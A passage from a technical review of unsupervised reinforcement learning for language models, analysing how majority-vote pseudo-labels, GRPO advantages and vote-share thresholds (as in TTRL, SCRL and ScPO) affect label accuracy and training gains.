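| 24 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 29 (as in group D) | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| 32 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A weak majority does not dominate the update as a whole. Eight matching rollouts contribute as much in total as 24 do, and two contribute half as much as 16.

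The last column partly supports Yan and colleagues. Some variants of GRPO, such as Dr. GRPO, don't divide by the standard deviation, so the total push is f(1 − f). The division raises it fourfold when two rollouts match but only twofold when 16 do. Bay and Yearick express this as a weight of 1/√(p(1 − p)) on each unit of improvement, where p is the success rate. The weight is about 4.6 when p is 5% or 95%, and 2 when p is 50%. Compared with the undivided version, GRPO favours weak majorities, but it favours near-unanimous ones to the same degree, and a minimum vote share doesn't filter those out.

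Group C looked much less harmful than group D when judged by reward accuracy, but its total push towards its wrong answer is about 50% larger than D's (0.43 against 0.29). Discarding C therefore prevents more immediate movement in the wrong direction than its 66% reward accuracy suggests.

The harm in group D comes from penalizing a correct answer. One of its three dissenting rollouts gave the true answer, and all three get an advantage of −√(29/3), or −3.11. Each of the three correct rollouts in group C gets only −0.58. If 31 of 32 rollouts agreed on a wrong answer and the last one were right, its advantage would be −5.57. The scaling that increases rewards for a small majority also increases penalties for a small minority, so a gate on vote share keeps the very groups in which a rare correct answer gets the largest penalty.

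By the same numbers, a correct label with eight votes would have supplied a push of 0.43 if the gate had not discarded the question, more than a correct label with 29 votes supplies. Measured this way, the questions that a gate discards are often more useful than the easiest ones it keeps. Coverage alone doesn't show this, because it counts a unanimous question as fully used.

Giving smaller rewards when the majority is weak would not reduce their effect on the update, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels any change of scale. To make weak majorities count for less, a designer has to apply the smaller weight after the division.

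The gate's effect on the size of the whole step depends on how the trainer averages over a batch. If the average still includes rejected questions, which contribute zero, the gate makes the step smaller. Wang and colleagues divide only by the number of questions that yielded training pairs, so each remaining question counts for more. The table also adds up advantages as if all rollouts with the same answer pushed the model in the same direction. Rollouts that reach an answer by different reasoning probably reinforce one another less, which would further weaken the push of an accidental majority.

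### The sharpening theorem

The totals describe one update, but a training run has many, and each changes the next vote. He and colleagues analyse this feedback for majority-vote rewards without a gate. They assume that training maximises the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the current model. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

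If an update solved this problem exactly, it would multiply the probability of every rollout with the majority answer by e^(1/β) and then rescale all probabilities to add up to 1. Let p be the total probability of the majority answer before the update. Afterwards it would be

p* = p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

In other words, the odds p/(1 − p) grow by a factor of e^(1/β). With β = 1 the factor is 2.72, so an answer that starts at 0.375 goes to 0.62, then 0.82, then 0.92. A real gradient step covers only a fraction η of the distance:

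new p = p + η · (p* − p)

The theorem states that p converges to 1 under two assumptions. The same answer has to win every vote, and every update has to cover at least some minimum fraction η_min of the distance. Near the end, each update multiplies the remaining probability 1 − p by a factor of at most about

1 − η_min · (1 − e^(−1/β))

He and colleagues state the rate as e^(−1/β) in their main-text theorem, but their proof obtains it only when every update reaches the optimum. With β = 1, that rate would cut the remainder to 37% at each step. If each update covered only a tenth of the distance to the optimum, 94% would remain after each step, and halving the remainder would take about 11 steps. The theorem also requires only that p rise at every step, which is too weak because p could keep rising but level off below 1. The minimum fraction in the appendix rules this out.

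They tested the prediction on four MATH-500 problems, training on each one separately with 1,024 rollouts per vote, enough to make an accidental change of majority unlikely. At the first step, the majority answers had between 7% and 15% of the probability. After 50 steps, they had between 98.5% and 99.8%, and the majority answer never changed on any problem. Four problems are a small test, but they show that the process can work with little initial agreement. A gate at 0.375 would have rejected all four at the start.

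The theorem does not involve the correct answer, so training can increase agreement on a wrong one. When Wang et al. trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME 2025, the average vote share rose almost to 1 while label accuracy stayed near zero. He et al. sketch a similar argument for rewards that don't use voting, such as sequence likelihood, where a more probable response always gets a higher reward.

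Lucky hits are the correct zero rewards that scattered mistakes receive when the label is wrong. Under the one-step formula, they cannot raise the probability of the true answer on the same question. The formula divides the probability of every losing answer by the same number, whether the answer is true or false, so the true answer loses probability to the wrong label along with the mistakes. If lucky hits help, they must do so through what the model learns for other questions.

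The assumption that the same answer wins every vote is doubtful when the vote is close and there are few rollouts. In such cases, a gate may have an advantage that the error bounds don't capture. Suppose the true answer has a probability of 0.375 and a wrong one 0.28, as the votes in group B suggest. If the wrong answer wins one vote by chance, a full update with β = 1 raises it to 0.52 and lowers the true answer to 0.25. The sampling error then becomes systematic, because later votes favor the wrong answer. An update that covers a tenth of the distance would leave the true answer ahead, at 0.36 against 0.30, but the next vote would be closer. A gate that rejects such questions can keep an early sampling error from having a lasting effect.

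GRPO does not follow the formula exactly, because it divides by the standard deviation, which makes the step size depend on the vote share. The update still moves the model towards the answer with the most votes.

### What a fixed threshold does as the model sharpens

He and colleagues do not analyse gates, so the effect of a fixed threshold is an inference from their formula. In the simplest case, training on one question does not affect any other. A question above the threshold receives rewards, which raise its vote share, so it passes again on the next visit. Its share approaches 1 whether the label is right or wrong. A question below the threshold receives no rewards, so its share does not change.

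In this case the gate selects questions once, on the first pass, so coverage stays constant. The label accuracy of the accepted questions also stays constant, because no favourite answer ever changes. The training signal from an accepted question is a push of up to 0.5 while its votes are divided, but it falls to almost nothing once they agree. Training therefore gradually stops without ever using the rejected questions.

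With a finite number of rollouts, an answer whose probability is below the threshold can still pass the gate. An answer with a probability of 0.25 gets at least 12 of 32 votes about 8% of the time, and if the other votes are scattered, it also passes the margin test. A long run on a small set gives such answers many chances to pass. Zuo and colleagues and Yan and colleagues both go through the AIME questions 80 times, so a question like this would be accepted about six times even if the answer's probability never changed, and each acceptance makes the next more likely. A larger vote makes the gate more selective at the same threshold. With 64 votes, the chance per pass falls to about 2%.

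But training on one question also affects answers to others. He and colleagues used a likelihood-based reward to train a model separately on six problems for which its most confident responses were mostly wrong, and its answers to two other problems changed from wrong to right. Vakada and colleagues added a small set of parameters to Qwen2.5-7B and trained them on MATH-500 with majority-vote rewards, and accuracy on 4,500 other problems rose from 46.3% to 70.9%. The effect can also be harmful. When He and colleagues made 1,024 updates using labels from a single initial round of votes, the model's answers came to match those labels completely, and its accuracy on three competition benchmarks fell to zero.

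For a rejected question, this influence is the only source of change, and it may correct a wrong preferred answer. Rejecting a question therefore does more than avoid one bad update, because it also leaves the model's answer open to correction. If the gate accepts a question with a wrong label, the pseudo-rewards push the model towards the wrong answer every time the question comes up, and this influence has to overcome that push.

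Training may also make the model more confident without making it more accurate. Suppose it multiplies the odds of the leading answer by 2.72 on every question. A question whose leading answer began with a vote share of 0.18 now reaches 0.375 and passes the fixed threshold, although the leading answer hasn't changed. The threshold now lets through the same questions that a threshold of 0.18 would have let through at the start. The same happens with a fixed threshold in FreeMatch's two-class model.

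The threshold would have to rise from 0.375 to 0.62 to keep admitting only the original questions. This supports raising it during training, but only to the extent that confidence has grown faster than accuracy. If the model has also learned to answer the newly admitted questions correctly, a higher threshold discards correct labels. Raising it to 0.62 would also not exclude group D, whose wrong answer had a vote share of 0.91 from the beginning.

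## Measurements without training: how often a strong majority is right

Five studies from July to September 2026 tested whether wrong majorities are weaker than right ones. They collected several answers to each question, counted the votes and checked the majority answer against the known correct answer. Apart from one small experiment, the models stayed fixed, so the results describe the labels a gate would accept on its first pass.

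### How closely agreement follows correctness

The largest data set comes from a graduate computer science course. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 rollouts that 53 participants sampled from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, mini and nano. Each vote used 50 rollouts. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, which gives four options per question, and AIME, where each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.

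Ding computed the rank correlation between vote share and correctness for twelve combinations of model, prompt and benchmark. All twelve correlations were positive, ranging from 0.20 to 0.59, where 0 means no relation. These values somewhat understate the relation because a label can only be right or wrong. Even if vote share separated right labels from wrong ones perfectly, the correlation would be only about 0.87 with half the labels right. For GPT-4.1 on AIME, where 17% were right, the maximum was about 0.65 and the measured correlation was 0.31, which is still weak.

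For a gate, label accuracy above a threshold is more informative. These are the GPQA results for a threshold of 80%:

| Model | Coverage | Label accuracy, all questions | Label accuracy, accepted questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini (three sets of runs) | 59–67% | 51–52% | 57–64% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason step by step | 59% | 58% | 72% |
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 48% | 52% |

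This threshold is more than twice the 37.5% that Yan and colleagues use in training, but about half of the labels it accepts are wrong for both the smallest and the largest model. With GPT-4.1, it rejects 23 of every 100 questions. About 15 of those had wrong labels and eight had right ones, so label accuracy rises by only four points.

GPT-4.1 had a higher mean vote share than mini on the same questions (89% against 82%), but it was no more accurate. The participants had written their own prompts, and nobody had recorded which version of each model they used, so Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with fixed model versions, a single prompt and 20 rollouts per question. The vote shares were again 89% and 82%, and both models had a label accuracy of 48%.

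Smaller models from other developers gave similar or worse results. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) drew 64 rollouts per question from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B on the 198 GPQA Diamond questions.

| Vote share | Qwen: questions | Qwen: label accuracy | Llama: questions | Llama: label accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% to under 50% | 56 | 33.9% | 79 | 30.4% |
| 50% to under 75% | 83 | 27.7% | 84 | 33.3% |
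| 75% to 100% | 59 | 52.5% | 35 | 28.6% |

For Qwen, a threshold of 50% would discard 56 questions and raise label accuracy only from 36.9% to 38.0%. A threshold of 75% would raise it to 52.5% but keep only 30% of the questions. For Llama, the strongest majorities were the least accurate. Only ten of the 35 labels in that group were right, so the reversal may be due to chance, but there is no sign that a threshold would help.

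High agreement is a stronger sign that the majority is right on AIME. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) reanalysed Ding's data and looked at the 20% of votes with the highest agreement. For GPT-4.1 mini, label accuracy was 74% in that group, compared with 31% over all AIME votes. For GPT-4.1, it was 17% over all AIME votes and 42% in the high-agreement group, so most of its strongest majorities were still wrong.

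All these figures are for vote share, and none of the five studies tests the leader's margin over the runner-up. In the nearest evidence, Zhang and colleagues compared vote share with the chance that two randomly chosen votes agree, which depends on the whole distribution of votes. They used the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right label gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one (0.5 is chance). The AUROC was 0.770 for vote share and 0.769 for the chance of agreement, so the extra information about the losing answers did not help.

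### Questions on which voting hurts

For each question, Bahuguna also compared the chance that a single rollout is right with the chance that a vote among 64 rollouts is right. Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama, but average accuracy rose from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

A majority vote returns the model's most likely answer more often than a single rollout does. If that answer is wrong, voting can lower accuracy by at most the single-rollout accuracy, but if it is right, voting can raise accuracy by much more. Voting can therefore produce many small losses and a few large gains. The largest gain was 66 points for Qwen and 70 for Llama.

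The percentages mostly count systematic errors on questions that the model sometimes answers correctly. A question that it never answers correctly does not count as harmed, because voting cannot lower an accuracy of zero. The result therefore does not mean that single rollouts would make better labels. In TTRL, though, the rewards on the harmed questions push the model away from right answers that it already produces.

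Bahuguna tried two low-compute ways to pick out such questions. The first took eight rollouts and accepted their majority answer if it had at least 75% of the votes, and otherwise held a vote among 64. Compared with always using 64, this kept accuracy within 0.2 points for both models and used 63% of the rollouts for Qwen and 71% for Llama. Ding likewise found that stopping once a consensus had formed saved 60% of the rollouts at the same accuracy. But Bahuguna's rule always returns an answer and only decides how many votes to collect, so this result is not evidence against abstaining. The table of vote shares is a better test of that.

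The second rule, which used mean token entropy, did not improve on plain voting either. Bahuguna attributed this to the answer token's small effect on the mean. Responses averaged 602 tokens, only one of which was the answer. In a sample of responses, mean entropy was 0.2232 with the answer token and 0.2237 without it, so the score mostly reflects how predictable the rest of the response is.

Confidence measured at the answer itself was a poor guide to whether the answer was right. Even when a Qwen rollout disagreed with the majority, the letter it gave was typically hundreds of millions of times more probable than the next option. Bahuguna infers that the reasoning has already determined the answer by the time the model writes the letter. Across all questions, 82.0% of right answers had very high confidence, compared with 76.2% of wrong ones. Among rollouts for the same question, there was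 no detectable difference between right and wrong answers.

Weighting the votes by confidence also made little difference. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested seven weighting methods on five benchmarks with eight models, counting the same model with reasoning on and off as two. None of the 280 combinations beat a plain majority vote after correction for the number of tests. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time. In a fitted combination of six signals for Qwen3-8B, a higher probability at the answer raised the predicted chance of correctness with reasoning off but lowered it with reasoning on. A gate based on likelihood could therefore select the wrong questions if the reasoning mode changed.

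### Why wrong answers agree

A strong majority for a wrong answer could arise in two ways. The model may consistently tend to give one wrong answer to a question, so independent rollouts repeatedly produce it. Or rollouts in the same vote may agree more than that tendency predicts. Zhang and colleagues use a simulated baseline to separate these possibilities.

For each vote with a wrong majority, they use other votes on the same question to estimate how often the model gives the right answer and each of the wrong ones. They then simulate independent votes with those probabilities, keep the simulations in which a wrong answer wins, and compare the winning answer's average share with its average share in the real votes. If that share is 60% in the simulations and 80% in the real votes, this baseline reproduces 75% of the agreement.

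For the GPT-4.1 models, the baseline reproduced 81–93% of the agreement on wrong answers on GPQA and 59–78% on AIME. A cruder baseline that spread mistakes evenly across the wrong answers reproduced only 34–55%. Zhang and colleagues also ran five open-weight Qwen and Gemma models on both benchmarks, using one prompt and four votes of 32 rollouts each per question. The baseline reproduced 100–106% of the agreement in all ten cases. They attribute the excess over 100% to estimating each preference from only three other votes.

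The open-weight result closely fits the theory of systematic errors, since that theory treats rollouts as independent draws. It is also closer to TTRL, which uses a single prompt. The unexplained part of the GPT-4.1 result may come from the participants' different prompts, since a baseline that lets preferences vary between votes more than accounts for it on AIME. Zhang and colleagues cannot separate the effects of model family and sampling method, and do not establish where the preferences come from.

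A different prompt can change even a nearly unanimous result. Zhang and colleagues paired votes by GPT-4.1 mini on the same GPQA questions from different parts of Ding's data. When the winning answer had at least 98% of the first vote, a different answer won the second vote 17% of the time. A gate that uses votes from only one prompt cannot detect this instability.

Different models also make some of the same mistakes. Ding found 15 GPQA questions that both GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 got wrong. The two models chose the same wrong option on ten of them, while their overall preferences among the wrong options would have predicted about five matches. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) reports an average correlation between errors of 0.68 for repeated rollouts from one model, 0.52 between Qwen models and 0.47 between models from different families. A second model would therefore catch some confident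 errors but share others.

### Reasoning makes errors rarer and more alike

Qwen3 models have a reasoning mode that users can switch on or off without changing the weights. With it on, the model writes a long chain of thought before its answer. Althoubi used this switch on the 8B and 32B models to test whether reasoning makes wrong answers more alike, with eight rollouts per question. If n of the rollouts are wrong and nₐ of them give the wrong answer a, the chance that two randomly chosen wrong rollouts coincide is

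collision = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

where the sum covers all wrong answers. If five rollouts are wrong and split 3 to 2, the collision is (6 + 2)/20 = 0.4.

Average collision on questions with at least two wrong rollouts rose in all ten comparisons. It rose from 0.30 to 0.49 for the 32B model on MATH-500, and from 0.65 to 0.77 for the 8B model on GPQA. A model makes fewer mistakes when it reasons, so the averages for the two modes cover different questions. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on questions where both modes had at least two wrong rollouts, and collision rose in all nine cases with enough data. Several of the individual differences could be due to chance, so the main evidence is their consistent direction.

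Reasoning also reduced the share of questions on which fewer than half of the rollouts were right, from 36.9% to 13.6% on average. The reduction was smaller on GPQA, where the share for the 8B model fell from 47% to 34%.

A gate on a reasoning model thus has fewer wrong labels to remove, but vote share is worse at identifying them. With reasoning on, the 8B model's AUROC of agreement fell from 0.952 to 0.918 on MATH-500 and from 0.869 to 0.805 on the other four benchmarks combined. The 32B model showed the same pattern.

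On MATH-500, replacing a single rollout with a vote among eight reduced errors by about a quarter, both for models with reasoning and for models without it. Accuracy rose by only 1.1 points for the reasoning models, compared with 3.5 points for the others, because the reasoning models already had accuracies of about 95% or more and little room to improve. An earlier version of Althoubi's paper attributed this threefold difference to concentrated errors, but Althoubi withdrew that interpretation.

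Althoubi also proposes that concentrated errors explain why Bahuguna's agreement rule failed. That cannot be the full explanation, because Bahuguna's two models have no reasoning mode. Wrong answers often coincide even without a reasoning mode, as the 0.65 for Qwen3-8B on GPQA shows.

### What multiple choice does to a gate

Multiple choice makes agreement easier to reach. If a model's wrong answers are spread evenly over three wrong options, two wrong answers will match a third of the time. With 32 random guesses among four options, some option gets at least 12 votes on about 32% of questions. That meets the share threshold of Yan and colleagues, although their margin test would reject some of these cases. Random guesses among a thousand whole numbers would almost never meet that threshold.

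A majority can also reflect the order of the options. When Ding shuffled the options of 48 GPQA questions, the label accuracy of GPT-4.1 mini fell from 50% to 29%, and that of GPT-4.1 from 46% to 39%. GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer had the same content in every order on only 35% of the questions. The sample is small and the accuracy ranges overlap, but the result suggests that part of the agreement comes from a preference for a position. Shuffling the options between rollouts would presumably turn some of this agreement into disagreement, which a gate could detect.

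Guessing limits any confidence score that comes from the model itself. Suppose a model knows the answer to a fraction K of the questions and guesses on the rest. With accuracy a and a chance c of guessing right, Althoubi derives

K = (a − c)/(1 − c)
highest possible AUROC = K/a + ½ · (1 − K) · c/a

The first term covers right answers that the model knows, which an ideal score would rank above every wrong answer. The second covers lucky guesses, which no such score can separate from unlucky ones. Gemma-3-12B had an accuracy of 38.6% on GPQA, so K is 18% and more than half of its right answers count as lucky guesses. Under these assumptions, the AUROC of such a score could not exceed about 0.735, and agreement reached 0.605. This limit is lower when the questions are harder for the model.

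The format also affects how well response length predicts correctness. Althoubi found AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.97 on open-ended mathematics, but only between 0.52 and 0.80 on multiple choice. Devic and colleagues had credited the usefulness of length to reasoning training, but on MATH-500 it worked about equally well for models with and without reasoning (0.872 and 0.878 on average). Althoubi's explanation for the difference between formats is that length varies with difficulty in open-ended mathematics but hardly varies in many multiple-choice tests. A threshold that works in one format may therefore fail in another.

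### Reading accuracy against coverage

To see what a gate can achieve, researchers rank the questions by agreement, accept those with the highest agreement first, and plot label accuracy against coverage. Each threshold is one point on the curve, with the strictest possible threshold at one end. A stricter threshold lowers coverage and usually raises accuracy.

Liu gives such points for a panel of four models: Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. Each model answers once, so the panel has only a few possible thresholds. OlympiadBench contains competition problems, and MMLU-Pro covers many subjects with questions that have up to ten options each.

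| Benchmark | Accuracy, all questions | At least 3 of 4 agree: coverage | Accuracy | All 4 agree: coverage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 95.6% | 94.2% | 98.5% | 85.0% | 99.5% |
| OlympiadBench | 73.4% | 71.8% | 88.8% | 53.4% | 92.5% |
| GPQA | 36.9% | 31.3% | 69.4% | 13.1% | 76.9% |
| MMLU-Pro | 45.8% | 77.7% | 55.9% | 48.0% | 70.2% |

The panel was also right every time it was unanimous on AIME, but it was unanimous on only ten of the 30 questions from 2024 and six of the 30 from 2025. Ten correct out of ten is still compatible with a true accuracy as low as about 74%.

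The table also shows how many right and wrong labels each step removes. Per 100 questions on MATH-500, requiring three matching answers removes about three wrong labels and three right ones. Requiring unanimity removes one more wrong label but eight more right ones. On MMLU-Pro, the first step removes about 20 wrong labels and two right ones, and the second removes another 20 wrong and ten right. The stricter threshold therefore removes many more wrong labels for each right one lost on MMLU-Pro than on MATH-500, although the remaining labels there are still far less accurate.

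If the panel is unanimous on a fraction c of all questions and unanimously wrong on a fraction u of all questions, its accuracy at the strictest threshold is 1 − u/c. On MMLU-Pro, u is 14.3% and c is 48.0%, which gives 70.2%. Agreement on the same wrong options raises u there. On GPQA, u is only 3.0%, but the panel is unanimous on just 13.1% of the questions, so even a few shared mistakes lower the accuracy substantially. Hard questions can therefore reduce accuracy at the strictest threshold by making correct agreement rare.

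Both ceilings are probably too low, because the panel's overall accuracy is suspiciously poor. Althoubi measured about 50% on GPQA and 76% on a sample of MMLU-Pro for the much smaller Qwen3-8B without reasoning. Liu inspected all six GPQA questions on which the panel was unanimously wrong and found that two of the answers were right but worded differently from the key. Counting them as right raises the ceiling from 20 of 26 to 22 of 26, or 85%. In another case, all four models gave an energy per mole where the key gives it per gram. Liu describes grading by option letter, but these answers look like free text, so the GPQA figures may not measure multiple choice.

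The curve for a panel of different models doesn't show how one model's votes would perform. On AIME 2024, Liu found that voting across four different models picked the right answer more often than voting across repeated rollouts from one model, but that agreement among the four was a poorer guide to correctness.

Zhang and colleagues' GPT-4.1 data give a more direct estimate for a single model. All 50 rollouts agreed in about half of the model's votes on GPQA, and the label was right in 59% of those. No threshold on vote share can do better with 50 rollouts. For GPT-4.1 mini with step-by-step reasoning, unanimous labels were right 83% of the time, but coverage was only 22%. In training, unanimous votes would give GRPO no signal anyway.

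### What fixed models cannot show

Training would change the curve, because sharpening raises vote shares. Even Althoubi's comparison does not measure this effect, since turning on reasoning mode leaves the weights unchanged.

Liu also ran one training experiment, without a gate, fine-tuning Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on solutions to GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 1.5 points with solutions that matched the model's own majority answer, by 4.5 points with those that matched the majority answer of three other models, and by 5.5 points with those that matched the true answer. For Qwen2.5-7B, the gains were 9.0, 8.5 and 10.5 points, in the same order. The model's own votes were a poor source of labels at the smaller size but nearly as good as the true answers at the larger one. Each figure comes from a single run, and the labels did not change during training,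 so the experiment lacked the feedback that drives sharpening in TTRL.

Counts of labels also don't show what a model would have learned from the rejected questions. For GPT-4.1 on GPQA, only training with and without the gate could show whether removing 15 wrong labels is worth losing eight right ones.

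## Training experiments with a fixed threshold

Several research groups have trained language models at more than one threshold, or with and without a gate. In most of these experiments, a moderate threshold works better than none, while a strict one loses much or all of the gain because it leaves the model too little to learn from. The best threshold ranges from an eighth to a half of the votes, depending on the method. Most of the test sets are small, and some of the largest gains come from other changes made along with the gate.

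### Preference pairs chosen by vote

Prasad and colleagues posted Self-Consistency Preference Optimization (ScPO) in 2024 and published it in 2025. ScPO trains a model on preference pairs instead of rewards. Each pair consists of two responses to the same question, and training makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one.

In ScPO, Llama-3 8B answers each question eight times. The chosen response comes from those with the most common answer, and the rejected response from those with the least common. Eight more responses, sampled at a higher temperature, provide extra candidates for the rejected response. A question yields a pair only if the most common answer reaches a threshold share of the votes. A related model writes additional problems, which must meet the same threshold.

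For each pair, the loss is

−w · [ln σ(β(c − r)) + α · (mean log-probability per token of the chosen response)]

Here c is the change in the log-probability of the chosen response since the round began, r is the same for the rejected response, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Prasad and colleagues set β to 0.5 and α to 1. The weight w is the difference in votes between the chosen and rejected answers, divided by eight. If the votes split 5, 2 and 1, w is (5 − 1)/8 = 0.5. A pair with a weak majority counts for less in training, because normalization doesn't cancel this weight as it cancels a smaller reward in GRPO.

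Two rounds of this training raised accuracy from 41.2% to 63.9% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 14.5% to 19.7% on MATH, a set of harder competition problems. Training on pairs built from the true answers gave 64.3% on GSM8K and 20.3% on MATH.

### What a stricter threshold costs

For the first round on MATH, Prasad and colleagues compared four thresholds. They used the true answers to measure how much more often the chosen response was right than the rejected one. They call this accuracy gap the "margin", but it is not a margin between votes.

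| Threshold | Votes needed out of 8 | Pairs | Accuracy gap (points) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no training | – | – | – | 14.46 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 6.7K | 18 | 15.44 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 2.4K | 44 | 16.34 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 1.8K | 57 | 17.36 |
| 0.7 | 6 | 0.7K | 68 | 14.76 |

A threshold of 0.1 filters out nothing, because every answer that occurs has at least one of the eight votes. Training at this threshold improved the model slightly, and requiring half of the votes roughly tripled the gain. A threshold of 0.7 produced the cleanest pairs, but the model hardly improved.

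Multiplying the number of pairs by the accuracy gap gives the surplus of correctly ordered pairs over reversed ones. This surplus is about 1,200 at a threshold of 0.1, 1,000 at 0.5 and 500 at 0.7. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.5 discards 4,900 pairs with a combined surplus of fewer than 200, so the model learned almost nothing from most of them about which answers are correct. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.7 discards only 1,100 pairs, but their surplus is about 550, so they were much more useful for training than those discarded in the first step.

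This calculation assumes that each stricter set is a subset of the looser one, which may not be quite true. Two thirds of the pairs at 0.5 came from the additional problems, whereas the 6.7K pairs at 0.1 match the size of the original training set.

Prasad and colleagues suspect that 700 pairs are too few, and not varied enough, to train a model with eight billion parameters. Training on 700 random pairs from the 0.5 set would have tested this. If that run had also failed, the small number of pairs would explain the failure. If it had succeeded, the more likely explanation would be that near-unanimous questions are too easy or too alike. The test set has 5,000 problems, so the sampling error of each accuracy is about half a point. The drop in accuracy between thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7 is much larger than that, but the difference between 0.3 and 0.5 is less certain.

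The threshold also explains only part of ScPO's advantage over simpler self-training. Prasad and colleagues applied the same kind of filter to a method that only imitates responses with the majority answer. After one round, this method reached 53.5% on GSM8K and 16.8% on MATH, against 61.0% and 17.4% for ScPO. Learning from the rejected response and weighting the pairs added 7.5 points on GSM8K.

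### Weights and a second round

To isolate the weights, Prasad and colleagues trained on the same pairs with w set to 1.

| | Unweighted (%) | Weighted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, round one | 58.53 | 61.03 |
| GSM8K, round two | 62.62 | 63.91 |
| MATH, round one | 15.92 | 17.36 |
| MATH, round two | 18.74 | 19.72 |

The weights raised single-answer accuracy in all four cases, by one to two and a half percentage points. With a majority vote among eight answers, the unweighted model scored higher on MATH after round two, 25.6% against 24.6%. The weights still mattered after the gate had removed the weakest majorities, which suggests that the gate had treated quite different majorities as equally reliable.

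For round two, Prasad and colleagues raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 on GSM8K and to 0.6 on MATH, because the trained model's answers to the same problem agreed more often. The number of original training problems that yielded a pair still doubled on MATH, from 0.6K to 1.2K, but it fell on GSM8K, from 5.3K to 1.4K. One likely reason for the drop is the higher threshold, and another is that a consistent model often gives the same answer every time, leaving no different answer to reject. Prasad and colleagues did not run round two with the old threshold, so the experiment does not show whether raising it helped.

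The first training round on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles whose answer is a whole table, used a much lower threshold of two matching tables out of 16, a vote share of 0.125. Accuracy rose from 11.6% to 17.0%, and then to 18.1% in a second round with a threshold of 0.5. Two rollouts are unlikely to fill in an entire table the same way by accident, so even weak agreement is informative. The rank association between votes and correctness was 0.92 on ZebraLogic and 0.68 on MATH. A sensible threshold therefore depends on how easily wrong answers can match, and a low one can be safe when they rarely do.

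### A gate combined with penalties

The gate in the earlier examples, which requires a vote share of at least 0.375 and a margin above 0.125, comes from SCRL (Selective-Complementary Reinforcement Learning). Yan and colleagues posted it in March 2026 and published it in July at ACL, a computational linguistics conference. SCRL keeps TTRL's voting and GRPO updates but also penalises some rare answers, because Yan and colleagues reasoned that a wrong answer is easier to recognise than a right one.

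An answer gets a penalty if its vote share is below 0.125 (at most three votes out of 32) and the rollouts that reached it have an average token entropy at or above the average for the question. The entropy condition exempts rare answers that the model wrote with confidence, since some may be right.

The reward for a rollout with answer a adds up three parts:

- the vote share of a, if a is the accepted majority answer
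- the vote share of a minus 0.125, if a is a penalised answer
- −0.1 times the difference between the entropy for a and the question's average

If we ignore the entropy part, each of the 14 rollouts in group A with the leading answer gets a reward of 0.44, the six with the runner-up get zero, and a penalised answer with a single vote gets −0.09. A stronger majority gets a larger reward. Without penalties, GRPO would cancel that difference in scale, so the grading matters only in relation to the penalties. If six of group A's rollouts were penalised singletons, each would get an advantage of −1.14 with graded rewards, compared with −1.67 with fixed rewards of +1, 0 and −1. The grading thus keeps the penalties from dominating the update. When Yan and colleagues used fixed rewards instead, Qwen2.5-3B lost 3.3 points on AIME 2025 and 1.7 on AMC.

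Yan and colleagues report that nearly all penalised answers on AMC were wrong. A high rate is to be expected, because a question has only one right answer and most rare answers are wrong. They also found that the average entropy on AIME 2024 was 0.208 for correct rollouts and 0.288 for incorrect ones. But these averages pool all the questions, and a model tends to be less certain and less accurate on hard ones. The penalty rule depends on a difference between right and wrong answers to the same question, which the pooled averages don't establish.

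### Abstention can still reward the leader

When training includes penalties, it still affects the model's most frequent answer even if a gate withholds the positive label, because GRPO compares each reward with the group's mean.

In group C, the wrong leading answer has eight votes, the right answer has three, and the other 21 votes are scattered. The gate rejects the leading answer. Suppose that 12 of the scattered rollouts have unique answers and high entropy, so each gets −0.09, and that all the others get zero. Again leaving out the entropy part of the reward, the mean is negative, so zero is above average. The 12 penalised rollouts get an advantage of −1.29 and the other 20 get +0.77, including all eight with the wrong leading answer. Without a gate, those eight would have received +1.73 each, so abstention removes only a little more than half of their advantage.

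Because GRPO rescales the rewards, even a penalty of −0.001 on the same 12 rollouts would produce these advantages.

The right answer's three rollouts also benefit, getting an advantage of +0.77, whereas TTRL would have given them −0.58. The penalties here move probability from scattered mistakes to every answer that is not penalized, which is a reasonable strategy if the right answer is one of those. However, the right answer's vote share of 3 out of 32, or 0.094, is low enough for a penalty. If its entropy were also above average, its advantage would fall to +0.16 and the leading wrong answer's would rise to +0.87.

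The entropy part of the reward has a similar effect. If a question has neither an accepted nor a penalised answer, only the entropy part is left, and GRPO scales it up to full strength whatever its coefficient. The model then moves towards the answers it wrote most confidently. By contrast, the abstention rule in *TRUER* (2026) gives every rollout in the group a reward of zero, so no rollout gets an outcome advantage.

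### Which parts of SCRL produce the gains

In the main comparison, Yan and colleagues let each model vote with 32 rollouts and trained it on 16 of them. These are the scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

| Benchmark | Untrained (%) | TTRL (%) | SCRL (%) | Difference between SCRL and TTRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 4.6 | 16.8 | 26.9 | +10.1 |
| AMC | 34.0 | 65.7 | 66.9 | +1.2 |
| MATH-500 | 46.5 | 85.7 | 85.6 | −0.1 |
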